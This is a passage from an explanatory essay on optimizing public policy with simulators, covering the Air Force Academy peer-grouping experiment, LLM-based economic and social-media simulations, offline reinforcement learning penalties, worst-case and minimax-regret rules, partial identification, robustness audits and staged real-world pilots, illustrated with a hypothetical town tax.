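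The new squadrons changed whom students spent time with. The model treated the whole squadron as a student's peers, but students choose a few friends and study partners within it. In a survey after the experiment, weak students in the optimized squadrons reported a share of weak study partners 17.1 percentage points higher than weak students in the control group did. The new mix of students would have produced 12.5 points of that increase if everyone had chosen partners at random, and the other 4.6 points came from weak students choosing each other more often. They also chose high verbal scorers less often than they would have by chance.

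Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, and they were recalling their first year a year or two later. Roommate records agree with their answers, though. Weak students in the optimized squadrons were 9.5 points less likely than those in the control group to choose a strong roommate, and the different mix of students accounts for only about half of that gap. The middling students may have gained because they were no longer mixing with weak ones. Carrell and colleagues say they can't be certain of the cause, and they can't rule out that middling students had been important in making strong classmates helpful.

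This policy would have passed a simple check of the support. In the past, the share of high verbal scorers among a weak student's classmates had averaged 28% and reached as high as 50%. In the optimized squadrons it averaged 38% and never exceeded 41%. This share was the only variable the optimizer used, and it stayed within its historical range, but the overall mix of students was far from typical.

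The policy would probably have passed a more careful check too. Some earlier squadrons had by chance ended up with many strong and weak students and few in between. Carrell and colleagues went back to these squadrons, using five different definitions to identify them. Under four of the definitions, the weak students had done slightly better than average, and under the fifth there was practically no difference. None of the five results was statistically clear, and the accidental squadrons may have been less extreme than the designed ones, but none of the results suggested that the policy would do harm.

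The model also assumed that each increase in the share of high scorers helped as much as the last, so only the rules about squadron size and composition limited how far the optimizer could raise that share. Carrell and colleagues allowed extreme sorting partly to make any effect easier to detect. A milder rearrangement might have worked as predicted, but they didn't test one.

The failure resembles the one Lucas warned about, since a relationship measured under one policy broke down under another. Here, though, it could break down without students anticipating the policy or even knowing about it, simply because they made friends in the usual way among an unusual set of classmates. One experiment can't show how often optimized policies fail like this, but nobody would have discovered this failure without the control group.

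### Tax schedules scored by simulated workers

Recent optimizers work with much more elaborate simulators. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a planner that designs income taxes for 100 simulated workers, all played by the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a skill level and a short biography and decides how many hours to work. The planner proposes a tax schedule, the workers adjust their hours, and the planner receives the resulting social welfare before proposing another schedule. Its instructions include the best schedule found so far.

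Social welfare here is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with more weight on lower earners. A worker's utility rises with income and falls with hours worked. In one version, it also drops if the language model predicts that someone with the worker's biography would be dissatisfied with the taxes.

Karten and colleagues' main comparison with real data concerns income. They drew the simulated workers' skills from a curve fitted to a US census survey, and the curve closely matches the distribution of American incomes. This comparison checks the simulator's inputs, but it isn't evidence about how many hours a real nurse or shopkeeper would work under a different tax. They report no test of the simulated workers' response to taxes against that of real workers.

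They compared the planner's schedule with the US federal tax rates and with schedules from the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets tax rates according to how strongly people's incomes respond to them. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the federal rates, and a Saez schedule found by adjusting the planner's solution raised it by 114%. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improved on Saez's solutions, but in these detailed results the Saez schedules did better with both seven brackets and three.

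The same simulated workers produced all of these scores. Karten and colleagues ran each schedule for a simulated year and measured welfare once the workers had settled. Rerunning the schedules this way can reduce random error, but it leaves any structural error in how the workers respond to tax. The federal comparison also differs from actual US policy, because the simulation returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal payments, which the United States has never done.

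Much of the gain may come from the dissatisfaction penalty. Language models set it so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility, so ending the dissatisfaction can double that worker's utility. In one example, a simulated entrepreneur says he is satisfied because he keeps 68% of his next dollar and his target is 65%. A planner could raise welfare sharply by moving tax rates just past thresholds like this one, but nobody has checked whether real entrepreneurs have them.

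When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-4o, the simulation reached 98.2% of the maximum welfare, up from 90.0%. They take this as a sign that more advanced models can produce better economic policies. The increase shows that the search got closer to the simulator's optimum, which is an improvement for real workers only if the policy that maximizes welfare in the simulator also does so in reality. The limitations they list include fixed skills, a single small model and a population of only 100, but not the lack of a comparison with how real people respond to taxes.

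### A social media feed scored by simulated users

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did more to test their simulated people in *PolicySim*. They trained a language model on posts from Twitter, now X, to imitate particular users, then used it to look for better ways to run a platform. The optimizer was a contextual bandit, a program that tries different actions, records the reward from each and gradually favours those with the highest rewards. In one task it chose which posts to show to whom, and the reward was higher when users with opposing views interacted without abuse.

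Huang and colleagues compared the simulated posts with real ones. The model correctly predicted a user's actual behaviour, such as posting or sharing, 65.6% of the time, against 60.6% for the same language model without the extra training. They also asked another language model to rate how convincing the simulated users were. To test opinion across the whole group, they fed in news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. Average opinion fell and then partly recovered, which they say matches the expected trend, but they don't compare it with polls.

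Most of these tests check statistical realism. None of them measures whether the simulator correctly predicts the effect of changing the feed, and the optimizer relies on that prediction.

| Measure | No optimized policy | Optimized policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions between opposing views | 4% | 56% |
| Average toxicity score | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Users spreading misinformation (separate task) | 40% | 24% |

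All of these results come from simulated users. An outside tool trained to detect abusive language scored the comments for toxicity, but the comments were also simulated. The training posts came from people using Twitter's real feed in 2020, so they are weak evidence of how those people would behave if more than half of their interactions were with opponents.

The optimized feed also moved simulated users' opinions on anti-abortion legislation substantially towards support. On a scale from −1 (opposition) to +1 (support), the average was 0.014 without the optimized feed and 0.376 with it. The reward didn't depend on average opinion, so it didn't penalize this shift. If real users reacted in the same way, a platform that only wanted more civil arguments would have changed its users' politics. If they didn't, the simulator would be wrong about one of the feed's main effects.

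Evidence from real users was available for at least part of this question. A 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, reports that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. Huang and colleagues could have checked whether their simulated users reproduced that result before searching for ways to show people more opposing views.

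## Limiting the search to what evidence supports

The council can keep the optimizer but change how it scores policies or which ones it considers. It can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each prediction, or rule out policies too different from those already tried. It can judge each policy by the lowest revenue that any of several simulators predicts, or work out what range of revenue is possible under assumptions the council is prepared to defend. All of these methods give up some predicted revenue so that the choice depends less on one simulator being right.

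### A penalty on uncertainty

The uncertainty penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Engineers face the same problem when they search a learned model for a better design using only past test results, a task called offline model-based optimization. Both tasks are prone to the optimizer's curse. *MOPO* (2020), a method for offline reinforcement learning, therefore replaces the reward r with a penalised reward:

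r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets how heavily that error counts. If u is never smaller than the model's real error, and λ is large enough, the total penalised reward is a lower bound on the true total. A policy that scores 30 after the penalty would then have a true total of at least 30. But nobody can confirm that u is large enough where there are no data.

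Developers usually estimate u by fitting several models to the same records and measuring how much their predictions differ. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is meant to capture uncertainty from lack of data rather than chance variation in the world. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several such measures with a model's true error on a simulated control task, and the spread between models followed the error most closely. That comparison required access to the true environment, which the council does not have.

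The town council could fit simulators A and B to its records, average their revenue predictions, and subtract λ times half the gap between them. The table shows which rate the optimizer would choose.

| λ | Chosen rate | Revenue if A is right | Revenue if B is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45.0% | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 41.5% | 32.6 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 39.6% | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 29.5 | 29.3 |

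Even with no penalty, including B in the average lowers the chosen rate from 60% to 45%. The optimizer stays at 30% only if λ is about 79 or more. The council can't determine the right λ from the town's records, so it has to decide how much possible revenue to give up to avoid a bad surprise.

### A limit on distance

A simpler rule is to consider only policies within some distance δ of one already tried. If the council allows rates up to five points above the highest it has tried, an optimizer using simulator A chooses 35%. A predicts revenue of 29.75 at that rate and B predicts 29.49, so the council can expect a gain of about 2.5 whichever simulator is right.

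Offline reinforcement learning has several versions of this rule. One family of methods, named after a system called MOReL, changes the learned model so that leaving the known region brings a bad result. Another method, CQL, has no explicit estimate of uncertainty. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that its penalty is equivalent to using

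u(s, a) = π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1

where π is the probability that the new policy takes an action and β is the probability that the old policy took it. If the old policy took an action 10% of the time and the new one would take it 50% of the time, u is 4. As β approaches zero, u grows without limit, so an action that never appears in the records is effectively forbidden.

The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines these ideas. It applies an ordinary uncertainty penalty inside the known region and stops a simulated run as soon as it leaves that region. Under the paper's assumptions, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the best policy's expected total penalty. This guarantee is useful when the best policy is close to the data. But if the best tax rate is 60%, the penalty there is so large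 that the guarantee is almost useless.

The council also has to decide how to measure a policy's distance from the data. The policy that failed at the Air Force Academy would have passed a limit on the one variable that the optimizer adjusts. A limit on the whole mix of students might have stopped it, but when the limit covers many variables, almost every new policy is far from the data in some respect.

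### The best worst case

The council can instead collect several simulators that fit its records and choose the policy whose lowest prediction is highest. If V(p, m) is the value that simulator m predicts for policy p, the rule is

choose p to maximise the minimum over m of V(p, m)

Decision theorists call this maximin. In the town, B predicts less revenue than A at every rate above 30%, so B's prediction is the worst case there. The best worst case is therefore the peak of B's revenue curve, where the rate is about 41.5% and revenue is at least 30.9.

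| Choice | Revenue if A is right | Revenue if B is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep 30% | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Best worst case, 41.5% | 32.6 | 30.9 |
| Highest prediction in A, 60% | 36.0 | 10.8 |

Choosing 41.5% instead of 60% forgoes about 3.4 in revenue if A is right and avoids a fall to 10.8 if B is right. That makes 41.5% a good choice for a council that can't tell which simulator is right, and both predict that it would raise more revenue than the town collects now.

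A penalty with λ = 1 leads to the same choice, because the average of two numbers minus half the gap between them is the lower number. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes penalties in general as a softer form of planning for the worst case.

However, the "worst case" covers only the simulators that the council has included. Adding the simulator in which residents tolerate taxes up to 40% and then leave quickly would change nothing, since it predicts 31.3 at a rate of 41.5%, slightly more than B does. But if the council replaces the 1000 in B's formula with anything above about 3,300, the new simulator still fits every record and predicts that a 41.5% tax would raise less than the present one. If the council includes every possible value, staying at 30% has the best worst case. The council needs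 a reason to exclude the most extreme simulators, and the town's records don't provide one.

### Bounds from weak assumptions

The economist Charles Manski's approach, called partial identification, makes the reasons for excluding possibilities explicit. The analyst starts with a stated assumption rather than with simulators, finds every outcome consistent with the assumption and the data, and reports the range. *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski 1997) assumes that a response moves in only one direction as the treatment increases.

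Suppose the council assumes only that the tax base never rises when the rate does. The base was 90 at 30%, so at 60% it can't be more than 90, and it can't be less than zero. Revenue is 0.6 times the base, so

0 ≤ revenue at 60% ≤ 54

This range includes A's 36 and B's 10.8. Its midpoint is the present revenue of 27, so the assumption doesn't show whether a 60% tax would raise more or less than the council collects now.

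A stronger assumption gives a narrower range. Suppose the council also assumes that the base falls by at most 2 for each percentage point of tax above 30%. Then the base at 60% is at least 90 − 2 × 30 = 30, and revenue is at least 18. The council can then look for the rate between 30% and 60% with the highest worst-case revenue.

| Most the base can fall per point of tax | Revenue at 60% | Rate with the best worst case | Lowest revenue at that rate |
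| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0 to 54 | 30% | 27.0 |
| 2 | 18 to 54 | 37.5% | 28.1 |
| 1.5 | 27 to 54 | 45% | 30.4 |
| 1 | 36 to 54 | 60% | 36.0 |

The recommended rate moves from 30% to 60% although the data are the same in every row. The base has so far fallen by exactly 1 per point, so the last row rests on the assumption that residents will never respond more strongly than they have already. Under that assumption, a cautious method recommends the same 60% as an ordinary optimizer searching A. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022), which chooses new eligibility cut-offs for a programme, relies on similar limits set by the researcher, but it searches only between cut-offs already in use, where a wrong limit does less damage than it would at 60%.

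Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025): the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. An example in his *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy* (2014) shows how much the assumptions can matter. He invented a population, so he knew how its members would respond to any tax. Their existing tax took 20% of income up to $100,000 and 30% above that, and raised $7,652 per person. He then worked out what an analyst who had seen only their behaviour under this tax could conclude about a flat 25% tax, which would actually raise $9,211 per person.

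| Assumptions, each added to those above | Possible revenue per person |
| --- | --- |
| People prefer more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| People within each of two broad wage groups have the same mix of preferences | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's preferences follow a standard family of formulas | $6,883 to $10,444 |

Even the narrowest range includes the present $7,652, so the analyst couldn't be sure that revenue would rise. Manski then also assumed that everyone in a wage group is equally willing to trade income for leisure as their relative rewards change. Economists often assume at least this much uniformity, but no preferences of that kind could have produced the higher-paid group's behaviour.

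He also questions the assumption behind the town's first range. Economic theory allows people to work either less or more when taxes rise, since someone who needs a certain income may work more. He suspects that studies mostly find less work partly because their models nearly rule out any other result. If the town's base could rise with the rate, 54 would no longer be an upper limit. The base fell after both earlier rate rises, which is some evidence against this, but the council has no evidence from rates above 30%.

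### When the simulators share an error

Penalizing policies on which simulators disagree and choosing policies by their worst predicted outcome both assume that simulators will disagree when one of them is wrong. If they all make the same mistake, the penalty stays small and the real outcome can be worse than any of them predicted.

For example, suppose that at rates above 40% residents hide 10 of the tax base by taking payment in cash, and that neither A nor B allows for this. If B is otherwise right, the base at 41.5% is about 64.4 and revenue is 26.7, which is below the 30.9 the council thought was its worst case and a little less than the town collects now.

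Simulators built on language models seem especially likely to share errors, because developers train these models on overlapping text with similar methods. If people write more about leaving high-tax towns than about staying in them, every model may learn to exaggerate how often people leave. Different models overestimated effects in Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments and in Hut and Masoero's marketing tests, which is consistent with a shared error. It isn't proof, because both studies also asked models to react to a message that real people might have ignored, and that could explain the overestimates.

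Suppose ten models' revenue forecasts each have an error with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation across the ten forecasts will then be only about 2.2, so anyone who uses it to measure uncertainty will underestimate the error by more than half. Averaging the forecasts only reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 4.5, compared with 1.6 if the errors were independent, and adding a thousand more models would barely reduce it further.

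The council would do better to combine simulators that base people's responses on different sources, such as a structural model estimated from household moves, a rule-based model and a set of language-model agents. The simulators could still all omit the same thing, but the omission is less likely to go unnoticed. Partial identification has the advantage that its range of 0 to 54 doesn't depend on any simulator, but it fails if its own assumptions are wrong.

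### Robustness audits

A single language-model simulator can also give very different answers when its designer changes details that shouldn't matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to test for this before drawing conclusions, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They distinguish between simulations used to suggest hypotheses, to explain why something happens, and to evaluate a policy. They argue that policy claims need the strongest audit because people may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions.

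Ye and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Pairs of simulated players played ten rounds. The instructions always described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, but the description was a paragraph of prose in one version, a bulleted list in another and a table in a third. They ran each version 30 times. When GPT-5.2 simulated the players, those given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose.

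| Model | Largest change in cooperation from reformatting (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 |

A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting hardly matters. The differences between models show that they don't share every weakness, so comparing several can reveal some problems. But the two most sensitive models came from different companies, so agreement between models from different companies isn't strong evidence that they are independent.

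Other details mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while changing how players' past moves were displayed usually shifted the cooperation rate by less than 10 points. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Showing users ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between people on the same side from 54% to 57%. The number of recent events that users remembered made no significant difference.

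Some changes of this kind show where a conclusion applies rather than revealing a flaw. When Ye and colleagues started the network with slightly more links between like-minded users, same-side interactions rose from 46% to 54%. They expect a real network to respond to such a change too. A change in punctuation or layout should not affect the result, and if it does, the conclusion depends on the software. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to say in advance which changes they will test and how they will judge whether the conclusion still holds.

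This suggests that the council should audit the optimizer's recommendation as well as the simulator's predictions. It could rewrite the residents' descriptions in several equivalent ways, repeat the search with several language models, and see whether the recommended rate changes. If the optimizer recommends 60% when the descriptions are in prose and 35% when they are in bullet points, the council shouldn't rely on either rate. Even if every version of the search recommends 60%, they may all share an error. Ye and colleagues accept that conclusions that pass an audit are still weaker evidence than studies of people.

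### Testing learned policies against calibration errors

The team behind the AI Economist took a similar approach to testing an optimizer's policies during the pandemic. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Each state set the strictness of its Covid restrictions on a ten-point scale, and the federal government chose the size of direct payments to residents. In the simulator, stricter rules reduced transmission and raised unemployment. The optimizer searched for policies with the best weighted combination of fewer deaths and higher economic output.

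The researchers calibrated the simulator on data from 2020 and checked it against the first four months of 2021, when it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. They also limited the search by allowing each state to change its restrictions at most once every 28 days. The learned policies were stricter than the real ones early on and then relaxed faster. In the simulator, the learned policies raised national welfare by 4.7% compared with the real ones.

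To see whether this gain depended on exact calibration, Trott and colleagues took the policies they had already trained and altered the simulator.

1. They multiplied the response of transmission to restrictions by factors from 0.85 to 1.15.
2. They multiplied the response of unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5.
3. They ran the learned policies and the real ones under each combination and compared welfare.

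The learned policies kept their advantage under most combinations and lost it only when the changes were large. This worthwhile test goes further than Karten and colleagues did with their simulated taxes. But it somewhat favours the learned policies, because they adjust to the infections and unemployment in each altered simulation while the historical policies stay fixed. Real governors would presumably have reacted too if the epidemic had gone differently.

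The bigger limitation is that the equations stayed the same. Within each version, a given level of restrictions always has the same effect on transmission, however tired people are of obeying them. Infections never cross state lines, and there is only one variant of the virus. Varying the strength of a response doesn't show what would happen if its form were different. Trott and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that no counterfactual data exist to rule out a spurious link between restrictions and outcomes, that the model extrapolates to situations nobody has seen, and that they don't endorse using the policies in practice.

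Such a test could mislead the town's council. Suppose the council tests a 60% tax by making A's response above 30% up to 50% weaker or stronger. The base at 60% then ranges from 75 down to 45, and revenue from 45 down to 27. The tax never raises less than the council collects now, so it appears robust to a 50% error in the response. Yet B, which fits the same records, predicts revenue of 10.8. B's response accelerates as the rate rises, and no multiplier in the test produces that. A more demanding test would run the policy in a simulator that a different team had built with different equations.

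### Does caution entrench existing policy?

Critics can object that these restraints favour whatever a government already does. A rule that penalises missing evidence also penalises new policies, because they have no record. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) presents this preference as a safety feature of its worst-case method, which keeps the existing policy whenever a departure could make things worse. The economist Samuel Higbee is less enthusiastic. In *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022), he points out that a maximin planner will adopt a new treatment only if it beats the old ones in every possible case.

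Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of penalizing uncertainty with a choice between two options. The first gives a reward half the time and is the only one in the records. A program with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the first option, even if the second would give a reward every time. Their alternative averages over the plausible models without a penalty and can respond to what happens, so it tries the second option briefly and keeps choosing it if it does well. Across 33 standard datasets, a full version of this method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, beat all earlier results on seven, and did best where the data came from poor policies.

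This is good evidence that penalties aren't always necessary in offline reinforcement learning, but it applies less well to taxes. The program in the example has 100 rounds, so a bad early choice does little harm, while a town that tries a 60% tax for a year may permanently lose residents. Ni and colleagues also still restrain the search by using uncertainty to decide when to cut a simulated run short.

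Another response is to judge policies by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. Under the minimax-regret rule, the council chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, so missing a good reform counts as a loss. If the council considers only simulators A and B, it would choose a rate of about 47.5%. The town would then collect about 1.6 less than the best possible amount whichever simulator is right, whereas the worst-case choice of 41.5% could cost it 3.4.

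Higbee applied minimax regret to an experiment in rural Kenya that had offered households an electricity connection at one of four prices, from zero to 35,000 shillings. He allowed fifteen prices in the same range and assumed that demand falls as the price rises, but by less and less. The rule assigned more than 97% of the population a price the experiment had not offered, so a method that accounts for uncertainty can still recommend new policies. But all the new prices lie between prices already tried, where his assumptions leave much less room for error than the town has at 60%. Nobody has tested the recommended prices on the households.

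When the council knows very little, minimax regret may not single out one rate. Suppose the council must choose between 30% and 60% and assumes only that the base never rises with the rate. Revenue at 60% could be anything from 0 to 54, so either choice could cost the council 27. Manski shows that a planner using minimax regret would often give different treatments to similar people. If the council taxed a random half of the base at each rate, and each household responded only to its own rate, the largest possible regret would halve to 13.5. But residents would probably object to paying twice their neighbours' rate, and taxing half the town at a rate that might raise nothing is a large risk.

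The critics are right that keeping the present policy can also do harm. If the town's schools are failing for lack of money, a guaranteed 27 may not be enough to fix them, and if a factory closes, even 30% may no longer raise that much. These are reasons to count the harm from inaction, but they don't make predictions at 60% more trustworthy. Caution is most justified when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as it would be if residents sold their houses and left. The critics' complaint is strongest against a permanent limit, because the excluded policies would never produce the data that could justify them. The council should therefore plan from the start to widen the limit if a trial goes well.

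## Small pilots of policies the simulator recommends

A pilot is a small real trial of a policy before an authority applies it widely. It produces data about the policy the simulator recommends while the authority can still change its mind. Backtests, natural experiments and holdout regimes compare the simulator with data about other policies, and a recorded forecast can't be checked until the authority adopts the new policy.

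Suppose the town's optimizer, limited to rates near those in the data, recommends 40%. The council picks 400 households at random, charges them 40% for a year, and compares them with 400 others who still pay 30%. Nobody in the town has paid 40% before, so the pilot widens the range of rates that the data cover.

A pilot can show that a simulator's model is wrong, which simulated households can't do, because real households behave as they do whether or not the model is right. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of policies designed by machine learning, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest that simulating events that never happened could help economists who lack the counterfactual data needed to refute a theory. But they add that such results are only as valid as the model is plausible and well fitted.

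A pilot also gives an estimate free of the optimizer's curse. The optimizer may have recommended 40% partly because the simulator overstates revenue at 40%. The pilot's estimate has error too, because chance decides which households take part, but that error did not influence the recommendation. If simulator A predicts revenue of 32 and true revenue is 30.8, the average over many repetitions of the pilot would be 30.8. At the Air Force Academy, only a trial of this kind revealed that the optimized squadrons had failed.

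The winner's curse also applies if the council pilots ten policies and adopts the one that does best. If all ten are equally good, the winner's result will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, just as it would be among ten simulated options. A second pilot of the winner alone would correct this.

### Choosing a pilot that separates the simulators

A pilot at 31% would teach the council almost nothing, because its rival simulators agree there. At higher rates they disagree more, so the council needs fewer households to tell them apart. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of households in each group is roughly

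15.7 × (s / d)²

Here d is the difference the pilot has to detect, and s is the standard deviation across households of the change in taxable value, in the same units as the tax base. Suppose s is 15. The table also includes the simulator, here called C, in which residents tolerate taxes up to 40% but leave quickly above that rate.

| Pilot rate | Base in A | Base in B | Base in C | Households per group to separate A and B |
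| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 85 | 84.25 | 85 | 6,280 |
| 40% | 80 | 77 | 80 | 390 |
| 50% | 70 | 55 | 50 | 16 |
| 60% | 60 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

A and B differ by 0.75 at 35% and by 3 at 40%. The difference is four times as large at 40%, so the council needs only a sixteenth of the sample. The last two figures show how fast the required sample shrinks, but they are too small for a real pilot, because sixteen households can't represent a town and the formula is unreliable for such small groups.

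The pilot should distinguish between simulators that would lead to different decisions. A pilot at 40% can't distinguish A from C, however many households take part. A pilot at 50% can distinguish A from both B and C. Distinguishing B from C at 50% would take about 140 households per group, but the council can skip that comparison if it only wants to know whether to adopt 60%, since both predict that revenue would collapse.

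The most informative pilots are also the riskiest for participants. If B is right, a 40% rate would shrink the participants' tax base by about 14%. If C is right, a 50% rate would shrink it by 44%, which would mean many families had moved or stopped earning.

The council should expect some recommended policies to do nothing. Hullman and colleagues report that when Cui and colleagues repeated psychology experiments with language models, the models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A council that uses such a model to choose what to pilot needs a pilot sample large enough to make a finding of no effect convincing.

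### Learned policies in paid games

Researchers have tried several optimized policies on real people, in online games played for money. Zheng and colleagues tested an early version of the AI Economist this way in 2020. In their simulation, four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, build houses for income and pay tax in ten periods. The optimizer set taxes to maximize equality multiplied by productivity, and with simulated workers its taxes scored 16% higher than those from Saez's formula.

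For the human test, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four systems in random order: no tax, US federal rates, Saez's rates and a learned schedule. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on income and effort in the game. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

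The learned schedule did about as well as Saez's rates on equality times productivity, and its only statistically significant advantage was over having no tax. It clearly beat all three alternatives on a second measure, which adds up the players' welfare with more weight on the poorer ones.

The policy with the 16% advantage in simulation could change its tax rates every period. The human test used one fixed schedule that had only been competitive with Saez's in simulation, so the result doesn't show that the 16% advantage vanished when real people played. Zheng and colleagues also removed trading from the human test because they couldn't build an interface that players found usable. In the simulation, trade between high-skilled and low-skilled workers had produced part of the learned policy's gain in equality, so that part couldn't appear in the human test. They also divided the income thresholds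 by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

Two choices weaken the result as evidence. Zheng and colleagues picked the schedule from several candidates and mention that some kinds of learned policy transferred less well, so human results may have influenced the choice. They also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was too low. They wanted to exclude games with lost connections or idle players. But a tax that discourages work also lowers output, so the rule could discard evidence against a bad tax.

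In the test, some players blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a rule for sharing money. In each of ten rounds, four players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player received ten coins a round, and the other three received the same number or fewer.

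The researchers trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to imitate how earlier players contributed and voted. An optimizer then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New human players tried the learned rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which one to use in a final paid game.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
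| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets an equal share | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Players get back their own contribution plus its growth | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |

Koster and colleagues expected the third rival to be the hardest to beat, based on results with simulated players, so they recruited more people for that comparison. In the most unequal groups, the learned rule won 47% of the votes against this rival, which is not clearly different from an even split. The learned rule won 63% of the votes against human referees who had practised dividing the money for about an hour.

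Koster and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison the council wants to make between A and B. They trained a second optimizer on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, then had people vote between its rule and the one learned from the imitation-based simulator. The imitation-based rule won 57% of the votes. The other rule had paid mostly the three poorer players, so the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone had less to share.

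But when all four players started with ten coins, the two rules performed almost identically and the vote was close to even. If the researchers had tested only groups whose players started with equal amounts, they would have had no reason to prefer either simulator.

These results show that an optimizer can find a rule in simulation that real people prefer. But a game is much easier to simulate than a town. The researchers wrote the game's rules, so their simulator only had to predict what players would do with a few coins. A simulator of the town also has to represent shops, house prices and tax inspection, and it may leave out something important. The players were strangers who could earn up to £8 in less than half an hour. They couldn't hide coins or move to a game with lower taxes, while a resident facing a 60% rate might hide income or move away.

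### Widening the search step by step

If a pilot goes well, the council can let the optimizer search a little further. Each round has four steps.

1. The optimizer searches up to ten points above the highest rate with data.
2. The council records each simulator's forecast for the recommended rate, then runs a pilot at that rate.
3. Modellers discard or refit the simulators that failed, and add new rivals that fit the larger set of data.
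4. If the result meets a standard that the council set in advance, the limit rises by another ten points. If not, the expansion stops.

Suppose that C is true but the council's optimizer searches A. In the first round it recommends 40%, and the pilot measures a base of about 80, which rules out B but not A or C. In the second round the optimizer recommends 50%, where A predicts revenue of 35. The pilot measures a base of about 50, so revenue is only 25, and the council stops and adopts 40%, with expected revenue of 32. If it had adopted A's original recommendation of 60% without pilots, revenue would have fallen to 12. With the pilots, only a few hundred households pay 50%.

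A's success at 40% did not guarantee success at 50%. Smaller steps would limit the damage from a surprise like this, but rival simulators' predictions differ less when the step is small, so each pilot would need more households to tell them apart. The process is also slow, since the council needs at least three year-long pilots to reach 60%.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, went through a similar cycle with another game. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule sets how much of the pool each player is offered, and the player decides how much of that to return and keeps the rest. The returned amount grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if the pool runs out.

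The researchers recorded people playing under a range of simple rules and trained simulated players to imitate them. An optimizer then searched for the rule under which simulated players would keep the most in total. In a test with 160 groups of real people, 40 under each of four rules, players under the learned rule kept about 150% more than under the best of three simple rules. That simple rule offered each player an amount proportional to what they had last returned. The learned rule also produced less inequality than the proportional one. It shared more equally when the pool was full, and it excluded players who returned nothing, but usually only for a few rounds.

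Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the learned one. It did about as well as the learned rule, first in simulation and then in a test with new people, even though the simulated players had not been trained on any data from the simpler rule. This is good evidence for the simulator, at least for a rule so similar to one that people had already tried.

For the next round, the researchers added data from 453 more groups, retrained the simulated players and trained a new rule. In a test with 80 groups under each rule, the new rule let players keep more than the simpler one did, but it produced more inequality and players liked it less. The optimizer had maximised only the total, so the pilot was useful partly because it also measured inequality and players' preferences. Players may have preferred the simpler rule partly because the instructions explained how it worked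 but gave only the aim of the new rule.

The simulator predicted that games would last 271 rounds on average under the original learned rule, compared with 105 under the proportional rule. This forecast remains untested because the human games in that test stopped after 40 rounds.

### Adding simulated responses to a pilot

Since pilots are expensive, the council might want to run a small one and add simulated households. Hullman and colleagues describe a way to do this, called statistical calibration, that keeps the simulator's errors from biasing the result. One version estimates an average as

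H − λ(S₁ − S₂)

H is the average outcome for the real households in the pilot. S₁ is the simulator's average prediction for those same households, S₂ is its average prediction for a much larger set of similar households, and λ is a weight.

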